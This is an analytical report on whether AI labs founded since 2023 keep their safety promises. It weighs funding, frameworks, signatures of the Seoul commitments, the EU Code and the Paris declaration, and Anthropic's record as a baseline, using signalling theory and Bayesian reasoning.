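# Safety commitments of AI labs founded since 2023: what can be checked, and what it shows

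## The new labs, what they promised, and how a promise can be tested

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, and a frontier lab is a company that tries to build one. Until 2023 only a handful of organisations did this work, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Since then investors have put billions of dollars into new labs, often on little more than the founders' research records. Some of those founders said they were starting again because advanced AI could be dangerous and they meant to build it more safely. Outsiders can rarely see inside a lab to check whether it is keeping that promise, so they rely on public evidence: signed pledges, policy documents, test reports, job adverts, and the models and their behaviour.

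Safety frameworks and model cards appear constantly in that evidence. In a safety framework, a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it intends to test its models for, at what thresholds it will act, and how. The current framework of xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, took effect on 30 June 2026. xAI (2026) names four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; humans losing the ability to direct or shut down a model; and large-scale manipulation. The company commits to going ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. A model card, or system card, is the report a developer publishes with a particular model on its capabilities, safety tests and limits. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is an example.

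A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are set during training. A model has open weights if the lab publishes them, which lets anyone download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have mostly kept their weights private and let customers send prompts through an interface (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* calls release irreversible and warns that users can strip out the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. A model with open weights is not necessarily fully open. When the start-up Reflection AI released its model Beam, it did not publish the complete training data or the training pipeline (Turing Post, 2026).

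### Six labs founded since 2023

The main comparison is between four of the labs below. Mistral and DeepSeek are useful additional cases because neither began with a promise about safety.

| Lab | Founded | Founders | Purpose as first stated | Main funding disclosed | First model released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | Build a safe superintelligence and nothing else | About $8 billion in three rounds, September 2024 to July 2026 | None by 25 November 2026 |
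| xAI | March 2023, announced that July | Elon Musk and eleven others | Understand the true nature of the universe | $6 billion, $6 billion, $10 billion (half of it debt) and $20 billion, May 2024 to January 2026, just before its merger with SpaceX | Grok-1, November 2023 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | Mira Murati, with John Schulman, Barret Zoph, Lilian Weng and others | Make AI better understood, more customisable and more capable | $2 billion seed round, July 2025 | Inkling, July 2026 |
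| Reflection AI | March 2024 | Misha Laskin, Ioannis Antonoglou | Superintelligent autonomous systems, starting with coding (stated March 2025) | About $4.6 billion in four rounds to spring 2026 | Beam, weights published 16 October 2026 |
| Mistral | April 2023 | Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample, Timothée Lacroix | An open alternative to a few dominant AI companies | €105 million seed round, June 2023; €1.7 billion, September 2025 | Mistral 7B, September 2023 |
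| DeepSeek | July 2023 | Liang Wenfeng | Research towards artificial general intelligence | Started on money from Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer | DeepSeek Coder, November 2023 |

Some of the funding figures are uncertain. NVIDIA (2026) announced its investment in Safe Superintelligence on 27 July 2026 without giving an amount. The $5 billion figure comes from press reports such as eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever's SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026). FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* adds it to earlier rounds of $1 billion and $2 billion to reach the $8 billion total, and warns that company-profile sites give contradictory totals, including a fabricated $14.1 billion. The last valuation figure is $32 billion, which Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* attributed to unnamed sources in April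 2025, ten months after the company was founded. FutureSearch dates Reflection's latest round to March 2026 and Turing Post dates it to April, but both report that investors valued the company at $25 billion before the new investment.

### What each lab said about safety

Safe Superintelligence made the plainest promise of the six. In November 2023 Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, joined other board members in removing the chief executive, Sam Altman, but within days asked for Altman's return. He left OpenAI in May 2024. A month later he announced a new company with Levy, an OpenAI colleague, and Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple (Hetzner 2024, *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*). Safe Superintelligence's *Superintelligence is within reach* describes a lab with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The three founders said they would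 advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead", and that their business model would keep short-term commercial pressure away from safety and security.

Sutskever said at the time that by "safe" he meant "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'", as quoted in GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?*. Trust and safety is the internet industry's term for content moderation. So the promise is about preventing catastrophe, and a rude or biased chatbot would not break it.

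This is a safety-justified founding because the founders gave safer development of AI as a main reason for starting the company, and in fact nearly the only one. Outsiders can easily check the pledge to sell nothing on the way to superintelligence, and FutureSearch found no model, product or paper by 25 November 2026. They cannot check whether safety "remains ahead", because the founders never said how they would measure safety or the lead. They can only partly check the claim about commercial pressure. Hetzner pointed out the day after the announcement that the founders had not explained how they would pay the bills and earn a return for investors, or whether they would cap profits.

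xAI is a harder case. Its stated goal in July 2023 was to understand the true nature of the universe, which on its face has nothing to do with safety. But Musk had offered a safety argument for that goal from the start. He told Fox News in April 2023 that an AI which cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, since humans are an interesting part of it, and he repeated the idea when he launched the company. The launch page also listed Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, as an adviser. On that evidence xAI too counts as a safety-justified founding, though of an odd kind. Musk was proposing a theory about which goal would make a powerful AI harmless. He was not promising tests, thresholds or restraint. The theory is also open to an obvious objection: researchers find laboratory mice interesting, and this has not done much for the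 mice.

By June 2026, xAI had expanded its mission. It now says that it pursues its original goal with AI that is "maximally truth-seeking" as well as helpful, and that "rigorous safety and security" go into the work from start to finish. This is a promise about conduct, and it is much more demanding than the earlier mission. It is fair to hold the company to it from the date of the document, but not from 2023.

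Murati, previously OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with the complaint that knowledge of how to train the best models was concentrated in a few labs and that users could not easily shape AI to their own needs. She did not give safety as the reason for founding it. In its 2026 essay on open weights, the company says it aims "to build AI that extends human will and judgment", and concludes that people who do the work should be able to shape their own models. A reader could also find a safety idea in that phrase, since an AI that extends a person's judgment presumably does not override it.

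Thinking Machines promised on its 2025 launch page to prevent misuse of its released models, to share methods for building safe systems, and to help outside alignment research by publishing code, data and specifications of model behaviour. In 2026 it added that releasing weights indiscriminately "is not a safe path forward" and said it planned to publish a more detailed framework, including the conditions under which it would stop. Outsiders can check each of these. The lab should be judged on whether it did what it said, not on whether it matches Safe Superintelligence.

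Reflection's position has moved the most. Laskin and Antonoglou left Google DeepMind in early 2024 and worked in secret for a year. In March 2025 they announced a plan to build a superintelligent coding system and extend it to other computer work. Turing Post observed that an announcement that month from Lightspeed, one of the investors, did not mention openness. Reflection AI's *Building Frontier Open Intelligence*, published in October 2025, introduced openness and included a paragraph on safety. It argues that open models let independent researchers find risks and develop fixes, while closed labs leave critical decisions to a few companies. The mission statement that Forlini quotes a year later says more bluntly that open systems are "also safer".

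Safety came into Reflection's public case about nineteen months after the founding, as a reason for a release strategy. In an interview with Turing Post, Antonoglou explained the change in terms of competition. He said the West lacked a strong open model on which to do reinforcement learning, and his company was in a position to supply one. Safety is not why Reflection exists, but that doesn't make its safety argument wrong. More people do find more flaws when they can inspect a model, though the same access helps people who want to exploit it, as the company conceded. The company can fairly be asked about the narrower set of investments it described that October: evaluations of capability and risk before release, security research against misuse, and standards for responsible deployment.

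Mistral and DeepSeek made no founding promise about safety, so critics can accuse them of carelessness but not of hypocrisy. They also serve as a control. If a lab that never claimed to put safety first publishes the same document or signs the same pledge as one that did, that document or pledge is at most weak evidence of which labs are sincere.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

A test of a lab's promises has to distinguish commitment from safety branding, which is safety language that does not change what the lab does when safety requires giving up time, money or capability. Committed labs and labs that are only branding themselves as safe both have reason to use the same words. Economists have two well-known results about such situations, one about statements and one about actions.

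Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), asked how much an informed party can convey when lying carries no penalty. In their model, a sender knows a number, which here could be how careful a lab is on a scale from 0 to 1. A receiver wants to act on the true number, but the sender wants the receiver to act as if it were a little higher. If the receiver believed precise claims, every sender would inflate them, so precise claims aren't credible. Vague ones sometimes are. In the paper's standard worked case, where all values are equally likely and losses grow with the square of the error, a sender who wants to be overrated by 0.1 can make at most two messages credible, in effect "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". If the sender wants to be overrated by 0.25 or more, no message conveys any information, and the receiver does as well by ignoring them all.

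A lab that is raising money on its reputation for care has an incentive to seem much more careful than it is, and readers should discount its descriptions of itself accordingly. Its statements are more likely to be truthful when its interests match the reader's. Safe Superintelligence had good reason to be truthful when it told potential recruits that there would be no product cycles, because engineers who wanted to ship products would have been a nuisance to it. A job applicant can therefore learn about the work from the same founding page that gives a regulator almost no information about the risk.

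Actions are better evidence than words, but only if they are harder for those who lack the quality being signalled. *Job Market Signaling* (Michael Spence, 1973) shows this with a model of hiring. Suppose employers cannot tell workers who produce 1 unit from workers who produce 2. Education doesn't raise output, but an amount *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so only the more productive workers, who spend 0.75 for the same gain, enrol. Employers can then use education to tell the two groups apart.

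The signal stops working if the bar is too low or too high. At 0.5 everyone enrols, and at 2.5 nobody does. So the burden of an act proves little by itself. Here, a costly signal means an act that is less of a burden for a committed lab than for an uncommitted one, and so distinguishes the two. Delaying a model by two months for outside tests might qualify, because the results partly make up for the delay if the lab wants them, but not if it wants only the reputation.

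Labs differ in wealth as well as in commitment, a complication that Spence's model of workers does not have. A company with billions in the bank and no customers can forgo revenue or hire a safety team more easily than one that depends on sales, even if neither cares much about the outcome. Some apparent signals of commitment will therefore turn out to be signals of funding.

### Putting numbers on a marker

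A marker is a fact about a lab that an outsider can check and that might bear on how seriously the lab takes safety. Its weight as evidence depends on how often a committed lab would show it compared with a lab engaged in branding. The ratio of the first frequency to the second is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds that a lab is committed by this ratio gives the updated odds.

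The figures in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured such rates and there are too few labs to measure them precisely. An observer starts with a 50% probability that a lab is committed to safety rather than using it as branding. If 90% of committed labs show a marker and 80% of branding labs show it too, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and seeing the marker barely raises the probability, from 50% to 53%. If only 60% of committed labs show a marker but just 10% of branding labs do, the ratio is 6, and seeing it raises the probability to 86%.

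| Illustrative marker | Committed labs that show it | Branding labs that show it | Probability of commitment if present | If absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and easy | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Rarer and harder | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

In the last column, a lab that lacks the common marker falls to 33%, almost as far as a lab that lacks the rarer one. We therefore learn little about a company from the fact that it made an easy pledge, but more if it didn't make one.

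Weak markers add up slowly. Five independent ones, each with a ratio of 1.125, raise an observer's estimate that the lab is committed from 50% to 64%, and it would take about fifteen to match the single strong one. Markers are also seldom independent. If the same small policy team signs the pledge, writes the framework and fills in the questionnaire, those are closer to one observation than to three, and a scorecard that counts them separately will overstate the evidence for the lab's commitment. The result also depends on the starting estimate, since an observer who began at 20% would reach 60% after the strong marker and only 22% after a weak one.

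Sorting labs into two types is a simplification. A lab can be careful about bioweapons and careless about its chatbot, or committed one year and not the next. The arithmetic is still useful because doing it requires asking whether a lab that did not care about safety would have done the same thing, a question people often overlook when they praise a lab's good deeds.

### Four questions to ask of every marker

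In practice no one can fill in the percentages, so it helps to ask about the things that would move them.

A promise can be tested by how much time, money or capability the lab gave up for it, relative to what the lab had. Writing a page of principles takes an afternoon. Holding back a finished model while competitors sell theirs loses revenue, and labs that promise safety for branding will do this less often than sincere labs, so it is stronger evidence of sincerity.

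One test of a promise is whether outsiders can check that the lab kept it. If they cannot, a lab that broke the promise can claim to have kept it, so labs that kept it and labs that broke it will make that claim at similar rates. Outsiders cannot check "Our safety always remains ahead." They can check a promise of external testing if the testers are named and free to publish, but mostly cannot if only the company describes what the testers found.

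A promise is better evidence of a lab's motives if the lab made it before the law required it. A legal duty pushes compliance towards 100% for both types of lab, so an observer learns much only from a breach. The European Union's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and a California law requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks took effect in January 2026. A framework from 2023 therefore deserves more weight as evidence of motives than a similar one from mid-2026, even though the later one may protect the public just as well.

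One test of a promise is whether the lab can withdraw it. A lab can take credit for a promise now and drop it when it becomes inconvenient, and a lab that makes promises for branding has good reason to do so. xAI, for instance, reserves the right to change its approach as it learns more. Any sensible company working on such new technology would do the same, so the clause is hard to hold against xAI, but it does mean that what happened to earlier versions matters. Charters are harder to undo than policies, and published weights are impossible to take back. Releasing weights shows only a commitment to openness by itself, and whether it was also careful depends on what the lab tested first.

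## Anthropic's first three years as a basis for comparison

Anthropic is the usual comparison for a lab that says it puts safety first, because it is old enough for outsiders to compare its early promises with its later conduct. Its founders also gave safety as a reason for starting it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that he and his co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020 because they felt its leaders were not serious enough about the need to build AI carefully. The ages below count from January 2021 and may be off by a month or two.

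### What Anthropic had done by the end of 2023

Anthropic published its first papers in December 2021, 11 months after it was founded. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by Amanda Askell and colleagues, studied how to train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and found that a model learned much more from ranked examples than from imitating good ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, used the weights of very small language models to work out what those models were computing. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in early 2025 that this second line of work, known as interpretability, had no commercial value for roughly its first four years, and that Anthropic kept a team on it throughout. *Constitutional AI*, published at 23 months, described a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own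 answers according to a written list of principles.

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022, when the company was about 15 months old, and had chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. Claude went on sale in March 2023, when the company was 26 months old, after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Amodei later put the delay at roughly six months, presumably counting from when Claude was ready to sell. He said the delay had "real commercial consequences", since Anthropic might otherwise have released Claude before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

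Anthropic's decision in mid-2022 to delay releasing Claude is fairly good evidence of commitment, because a lab that wanted only attention and investment would have released the model. But outsiders know of the decision mainly from Anthropic, and its commercial cost was much clearer afterwards, since nobody knew at the time how big the market for chatbots would be. It is also uncertain whether the delay slowed anyone down. In a forum discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter guessed, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI built ChatGPT partly because someone had seen or heard about a Claude demo. If so, the delay did less good than Anthropic hoped, but that would not make the decision less sincere.

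The first model card for Claude came with Claude 2 in July 2023, 30 months after the company was founded. In its March essay, the company had said it would soon make "externally legible commitments" to build models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. It made those commitments six months after the essay.

### The first Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, 32 months after it was founded, when no other major AI company had published such a policy. Anthropic acknowledged that the non-profit Alignment Research Center had first suggested such policies, and it thanked the centre's testing team, ARC Evals (now METR), for its help (Anthropic, 2023).

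Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. It put Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous knowledge but are too unreliable to be much more useful than a search engine. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Before training such a model, the company had to have security good enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the weights. It could deploy the model only after experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

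Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release if its models advanced faster than these safeguards, and to managing its finances so that it could afford to do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on British government policy, called this "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the document.

A model can improve a lot between two tests, so it might pass the first and become dangerous before the second. To guard against this, Anthropic aimed to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, meaning the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. It also aimed for its tests to trigger an alarm at a sixth of the level where it expected real danger. If the danger starts at 60 units, for example, the alarm is set at 10. A model tested at 9 passes, and the next test, at 36, triggers the alarm while the model is still well below 60.

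Two details of the policy became important later. Anthropic measured risk against a world without other advanced AI, and a footnote explained that a rival's dangerous model would not make a dangerous model of its own acceptable. It also allowed itself to loosen the rules substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic would do most of the checking itself. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, admitted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks* that a lab which both releases and tests models faces "a temptation to make the tests too easy". For that reason, the board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

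### The newer labs at the same age

| Lab | Age at first public model | Age in December 2026 | Date it reaches 32 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 months | 71 months | September 2023 |
| Safe Superintelligence | None at 29 months | 30 months | February 2027 |
| xAI | 8 months | 45 months | November 2025 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 17 months | 22 months | October 2027 |
| Reflection AI | 31 months | 33 months | November 2026 |
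| Mistral | 5 months | 44 months | December 2025 |
| DeepSeek | 4 months | 41 months | March 2026 |

By this measure, it is too early to say that Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines has been slower than Anthropic to produce a safety framework. Research can already be compared. Anthropic had published papers 11 months after its founding, while Safe Superintelligence had published none after 29 months.

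xAI comes out ahead of Anthropic on one count. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025, at 23 months, when Anthropic had needed 32. But xAI had by then signed an international pledge to publish one that month, and it had several other companies' frameworks to learn from. Comparing labs by age is misleading for anything that depends on what the rest of the industry has already done.

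Anthropic operated for 22 months before ChatGPT was released. It had few rivals then and could hold back a model without losing customers to them, so a lab that accepts a similar delay today is probably giving up more. Publishing a safety policy, however, probably takes less commitment now than it did for Anthropic, which wrote its policy before any law required one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

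A more serious problem is that people chose Anthropic as the example after it had succeeded. Someone looking for an exemplary safety lab in 2019 might well have picked OpenAI. It had a charter that put safety above winning, a record of alignment papers, and a recent decision to withhold the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months over fears of misuse. By 2021, the people who founded Anthropic had decided that OpenAI's leaders were not serious enough about safety. Anthropic had much the same markers in 2023 as OpenAI had in 2019, and with so few cases, nobody can say how often such markers are followed by good conduct.

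Anthropic also helped to write the standards that outsiders now apply. Its policy was the first of its kind, and companies and legislators borrowed from it, so Anthropic will tend to do well on scorecards that give credit for such policies. Its high marks are therefore less impressive than they look, though this doesn't make the standards wrong.

### How the pause commitment ended

Anthropic loosened the policy several times before it dropped the commitment to pause. In October 2024 it removed the sixfold buffer and widened the emergency clause, so that it could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In March 2025 it withdrew a promise that it would define its ASL-4 tests before it had ASL-3 models. On 14 May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders, and later that month it applied ASL-3 safeguards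 to a model for the first time.

Anthropic gives a reasonable defence of the May change in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argues that the main worry at ASL-3 was large numbers of people getting unguarded help with weapons, and that they were more likely to get it by tricking the model than from an employee who stole it. Even so, Anthropic relaxed some requirements shortly before it had to meet them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version from that May, still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

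Version 3.0 ended that commitment on 24 February 2026. The strongest safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic bound itself to a shorter list that included keeping its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic also added a roadmap of public but non-binding safety goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months on how dangerous its models are and why it is going ahead with them.

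Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, still contains a narrower promise to delay. Anthropic will hold back a "highly capable" model in two situations: when it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or when all its close competitors can make that case and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if it comes with a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In other circumstances, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" a pause.

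Anthropic (2026) explained the change mainly as a problem of collective action. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. The company had also expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they had not. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Governments had also moved slowly, and no single company could provide the security needed at the highest levels.

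Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he saw no plausible way to protect future models from state-backed thieves in the time available without a pause, perhaps of years, or something with much the same effect. Staff assessing a model therefore knew how disruptive a finding of danger would be, and he worried that this was distorting their judgement.

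Many critics agree that the old policy could not work. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called it unworkable and said Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should answer for them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects Habryka's comments along with others. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. In an earlier exchange, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had rebuked someone for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. After version 3.0, Hubinger replied that the conditions had been clear and that he had never claimed they could not change. Habryka answered, in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

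Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. His claim that the policy always had language to cover a situation where rivals did not adopt similar commitments is less convincing. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 text had only the narrow emergency clause, and the broad one came a year later. The critics have the stronger case on this point, since a reader in 2023 could reasonably have taken the pause for a promise.

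It is harder to say whether dropping it made the world less safe. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later changed their minds, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They still worry that other labs will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

### What the early record predicted

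Anthropic mostly continued the safety work it had started. It kept its interpretability team and built the ASL-3 safeguards it had described in 2023. Karnofsky believes that the company would not have made its models so hard to trick into helping with weapons without something like the policy. He is not a neutral source, though he also says he is unsure the effort was worth it. The new roadmap has had at least one early success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met a goal for attacking its own safeguards in October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule, though Anthropic itself judged whether the goal was met.

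Anthropic's early record was a poor predictor of what it would do when restraint meant falling behind. Holding Claude back in 2022 helped persuade people that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Mowshowitz quotes Ruben Bloom, who says employees told him so that year, and describes Claude as very clearly at the frontier by 2026. Anthropic may never have made that promise in public, which is a good reason to give no weight to private assurances from a lab's staff, but its written promise to pause did not last either.

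Nine months after dropping that promise, Anthropic did delay a model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead described a pause in general release rather than in training. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. In the same announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a halt to AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable".

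The delay is some evidence of commitment, but investors evidently did not expect it to hurt the company, since the shares rose about 7% at the opening. It also came after heavy criticism. Days before the company's stock-market debut earlier in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, whose director had advised xAI at its launch, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real sacrifice, but six weeks is probably too short to count. In December, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company and sometimes doesn't.

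Mowshowitz had also written in April that he had more hope of a lab taking a stand now than of it keeping a promise to take one later. Anthropic's history supports his view, though it is only one company. For the newer labs, this means giving more weight to research teams already working and safeguards already in use than to pledges about what a lab will do once its models become dangerous.

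## Signatures: the Seoul commitments and the EU Code of Practice

On 21 May 2024, eight months after Anthropic wrote its pause commitment alone, 16 companies made a similar promise together at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul. They signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), or the Seoul commitments. Signing was voluntary, and neither government attached a penalty for breaking the promise.

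### What a Seoul signatory promised

The eight commitments fall under three outcomes, and most of the substance is in the first, managing risk. Signatories promise to assess the risks of their frontier models before releasing them and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also promise to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they will keep their models below them, and decide in advance what they will do if a model reaches one. Finally, they promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot bring its risk back under the threshold. The UK government featured this last promise prominently in its press release and noted that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had made it too.

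The second outcome is accountability, which means giving people inside the company clear responsibility for the work and enough resources to do it. The third is transparency, which means publishing how the company is carrying out its commitments, unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Signatories also explain what role outsiders, such as governments and academics, play in their risk assessments.

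The only commitment with a deadline required every signatory to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Anyone can check whether a company published one by then. The promise to hold back models that are too risky is much harder to check, because each company sets its own risk thresholds, and a lab that sets them high enough can release almost anything without breaking its promise.

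An earlier pledge had already given some reason for doubt. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to allow testing of their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cited a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

### Who signed, and who could have

The original 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined later, bringing the total to 20, which is also the Longterm Wiki's count. Of the 20, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese start-up 01.AI began work in 2023 or later.

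Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab did not exist when companies signed the commitments in Seoul. But companies could join afterwards, and the UK government added new names to its page as late as 7 February 2025, so Safe Superintelligence had almost eight months to join. Thinking Machines launched later that month, and the official page has not changed since, so it is unclear whether companies can still join in practice.

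Reflection AI was two months old and working in secret at the time of the Seoul summit, so its absence that day is easy to excuse. DeepSeek's absence is harder to excuse, because it was ten months old and had released several models. Being Chinese was no obstacle, since Zhipu, another Chinese lab, signed on the first day.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act has placed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The EU Code of Practice, published three weeks earlier, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts wrote the code, which has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The first is mainly a standard form for documenting a model, and the second covers adopting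 a policy to comply with EU copyright law.

The safety and security chapter is for the few companies whose models pose "systemic risk" under the Act. The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's drafters gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. The chapter is voluntary. However, a company with such a model must meet the legal duties behind it, and if it doesn't sign, it must show in some other way that it meets them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

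*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten safety and security commitments. A signatory writes a safety framework and always examines four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It goes ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It also protects the weights from theft, reports serious incidents and, with some exceptions, brings in independent evaluators.

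Much of this repeats the Seoul commitments. One large difference is that a signatory must send its framework, and a report on each model, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act. The public may not see these documents, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks.

The Commission offers signatories of the EU code less paperwork and more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A company might well sign for those reasons alone, even if it cared nothing about safety.

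xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the safety and security chapter and nothing else. In a statement that appears in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said it "supports AI safety". It regarded the transparency and copyright rules as harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025), which also noted that Google had signed all three chapters. Meta refused all of them, on the ground that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act itself.

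xAI's choice is open to two readings. It accepted the chapter on catastrophic risk, which is the one that matters here. It also turned down the chapters that would have had most to say about its training data, and those may have been the more expensive ones for it. Since the Act binds xAI on safety whether it signs or not, the choice is not much evidence either way.

### Where the six labs stand

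A further pledge followed on 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron brought together political leaders and AI executives. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork. Developers promised to disclose known risks, to support independent evaluation where "appropriate and proportionate", and to be able to shut down models under their control. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine companies, including only one of the six labs, Mistral. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted ten companies and reported that Google and Meta had not joined. The French safety group CeSIA told her publication that the declaration lacked teeth.

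| Lab | Existed in May 2024 | Seoul commitments | EU Code, September 2026 | Paris declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | No | No | No | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Safety and security chapter only | No |
| Thinking Machines Lab | No | No | No | No |
| Reflection AI | Yes, in secret | No | No | No |
| Mistral | Yes | Yes | All three chapters | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Yes | No | No | No |

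Signatures seem to depend more on a company's customers and governments than on its views on risk. Mistral ranks first among the labs by signatures, although its founders never made safety a reason for starting it. It sells in Europe and is based in France, whose president is keen to host summits. Safe Superintelligence, whose founders gave almost no reason other than safety, ties for last with DeepSeek. It sells nothing, so it has no model on the European market for the Code to cover.

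Thinking Machines' absence from the Code's list of signatories is slightly more informative than Reflection's, because Thinking Machines had released Inkling two months before the list's date. Reflection did not release Beam until the month after that date. If either company offers its models in the EU, the law applies to it whether or not it signs.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). A company with sales of €2 billion would risk a fine of up to €60 million, while a start-up with sales of €100 million would risk up to €15 million, or 15% of its sales.

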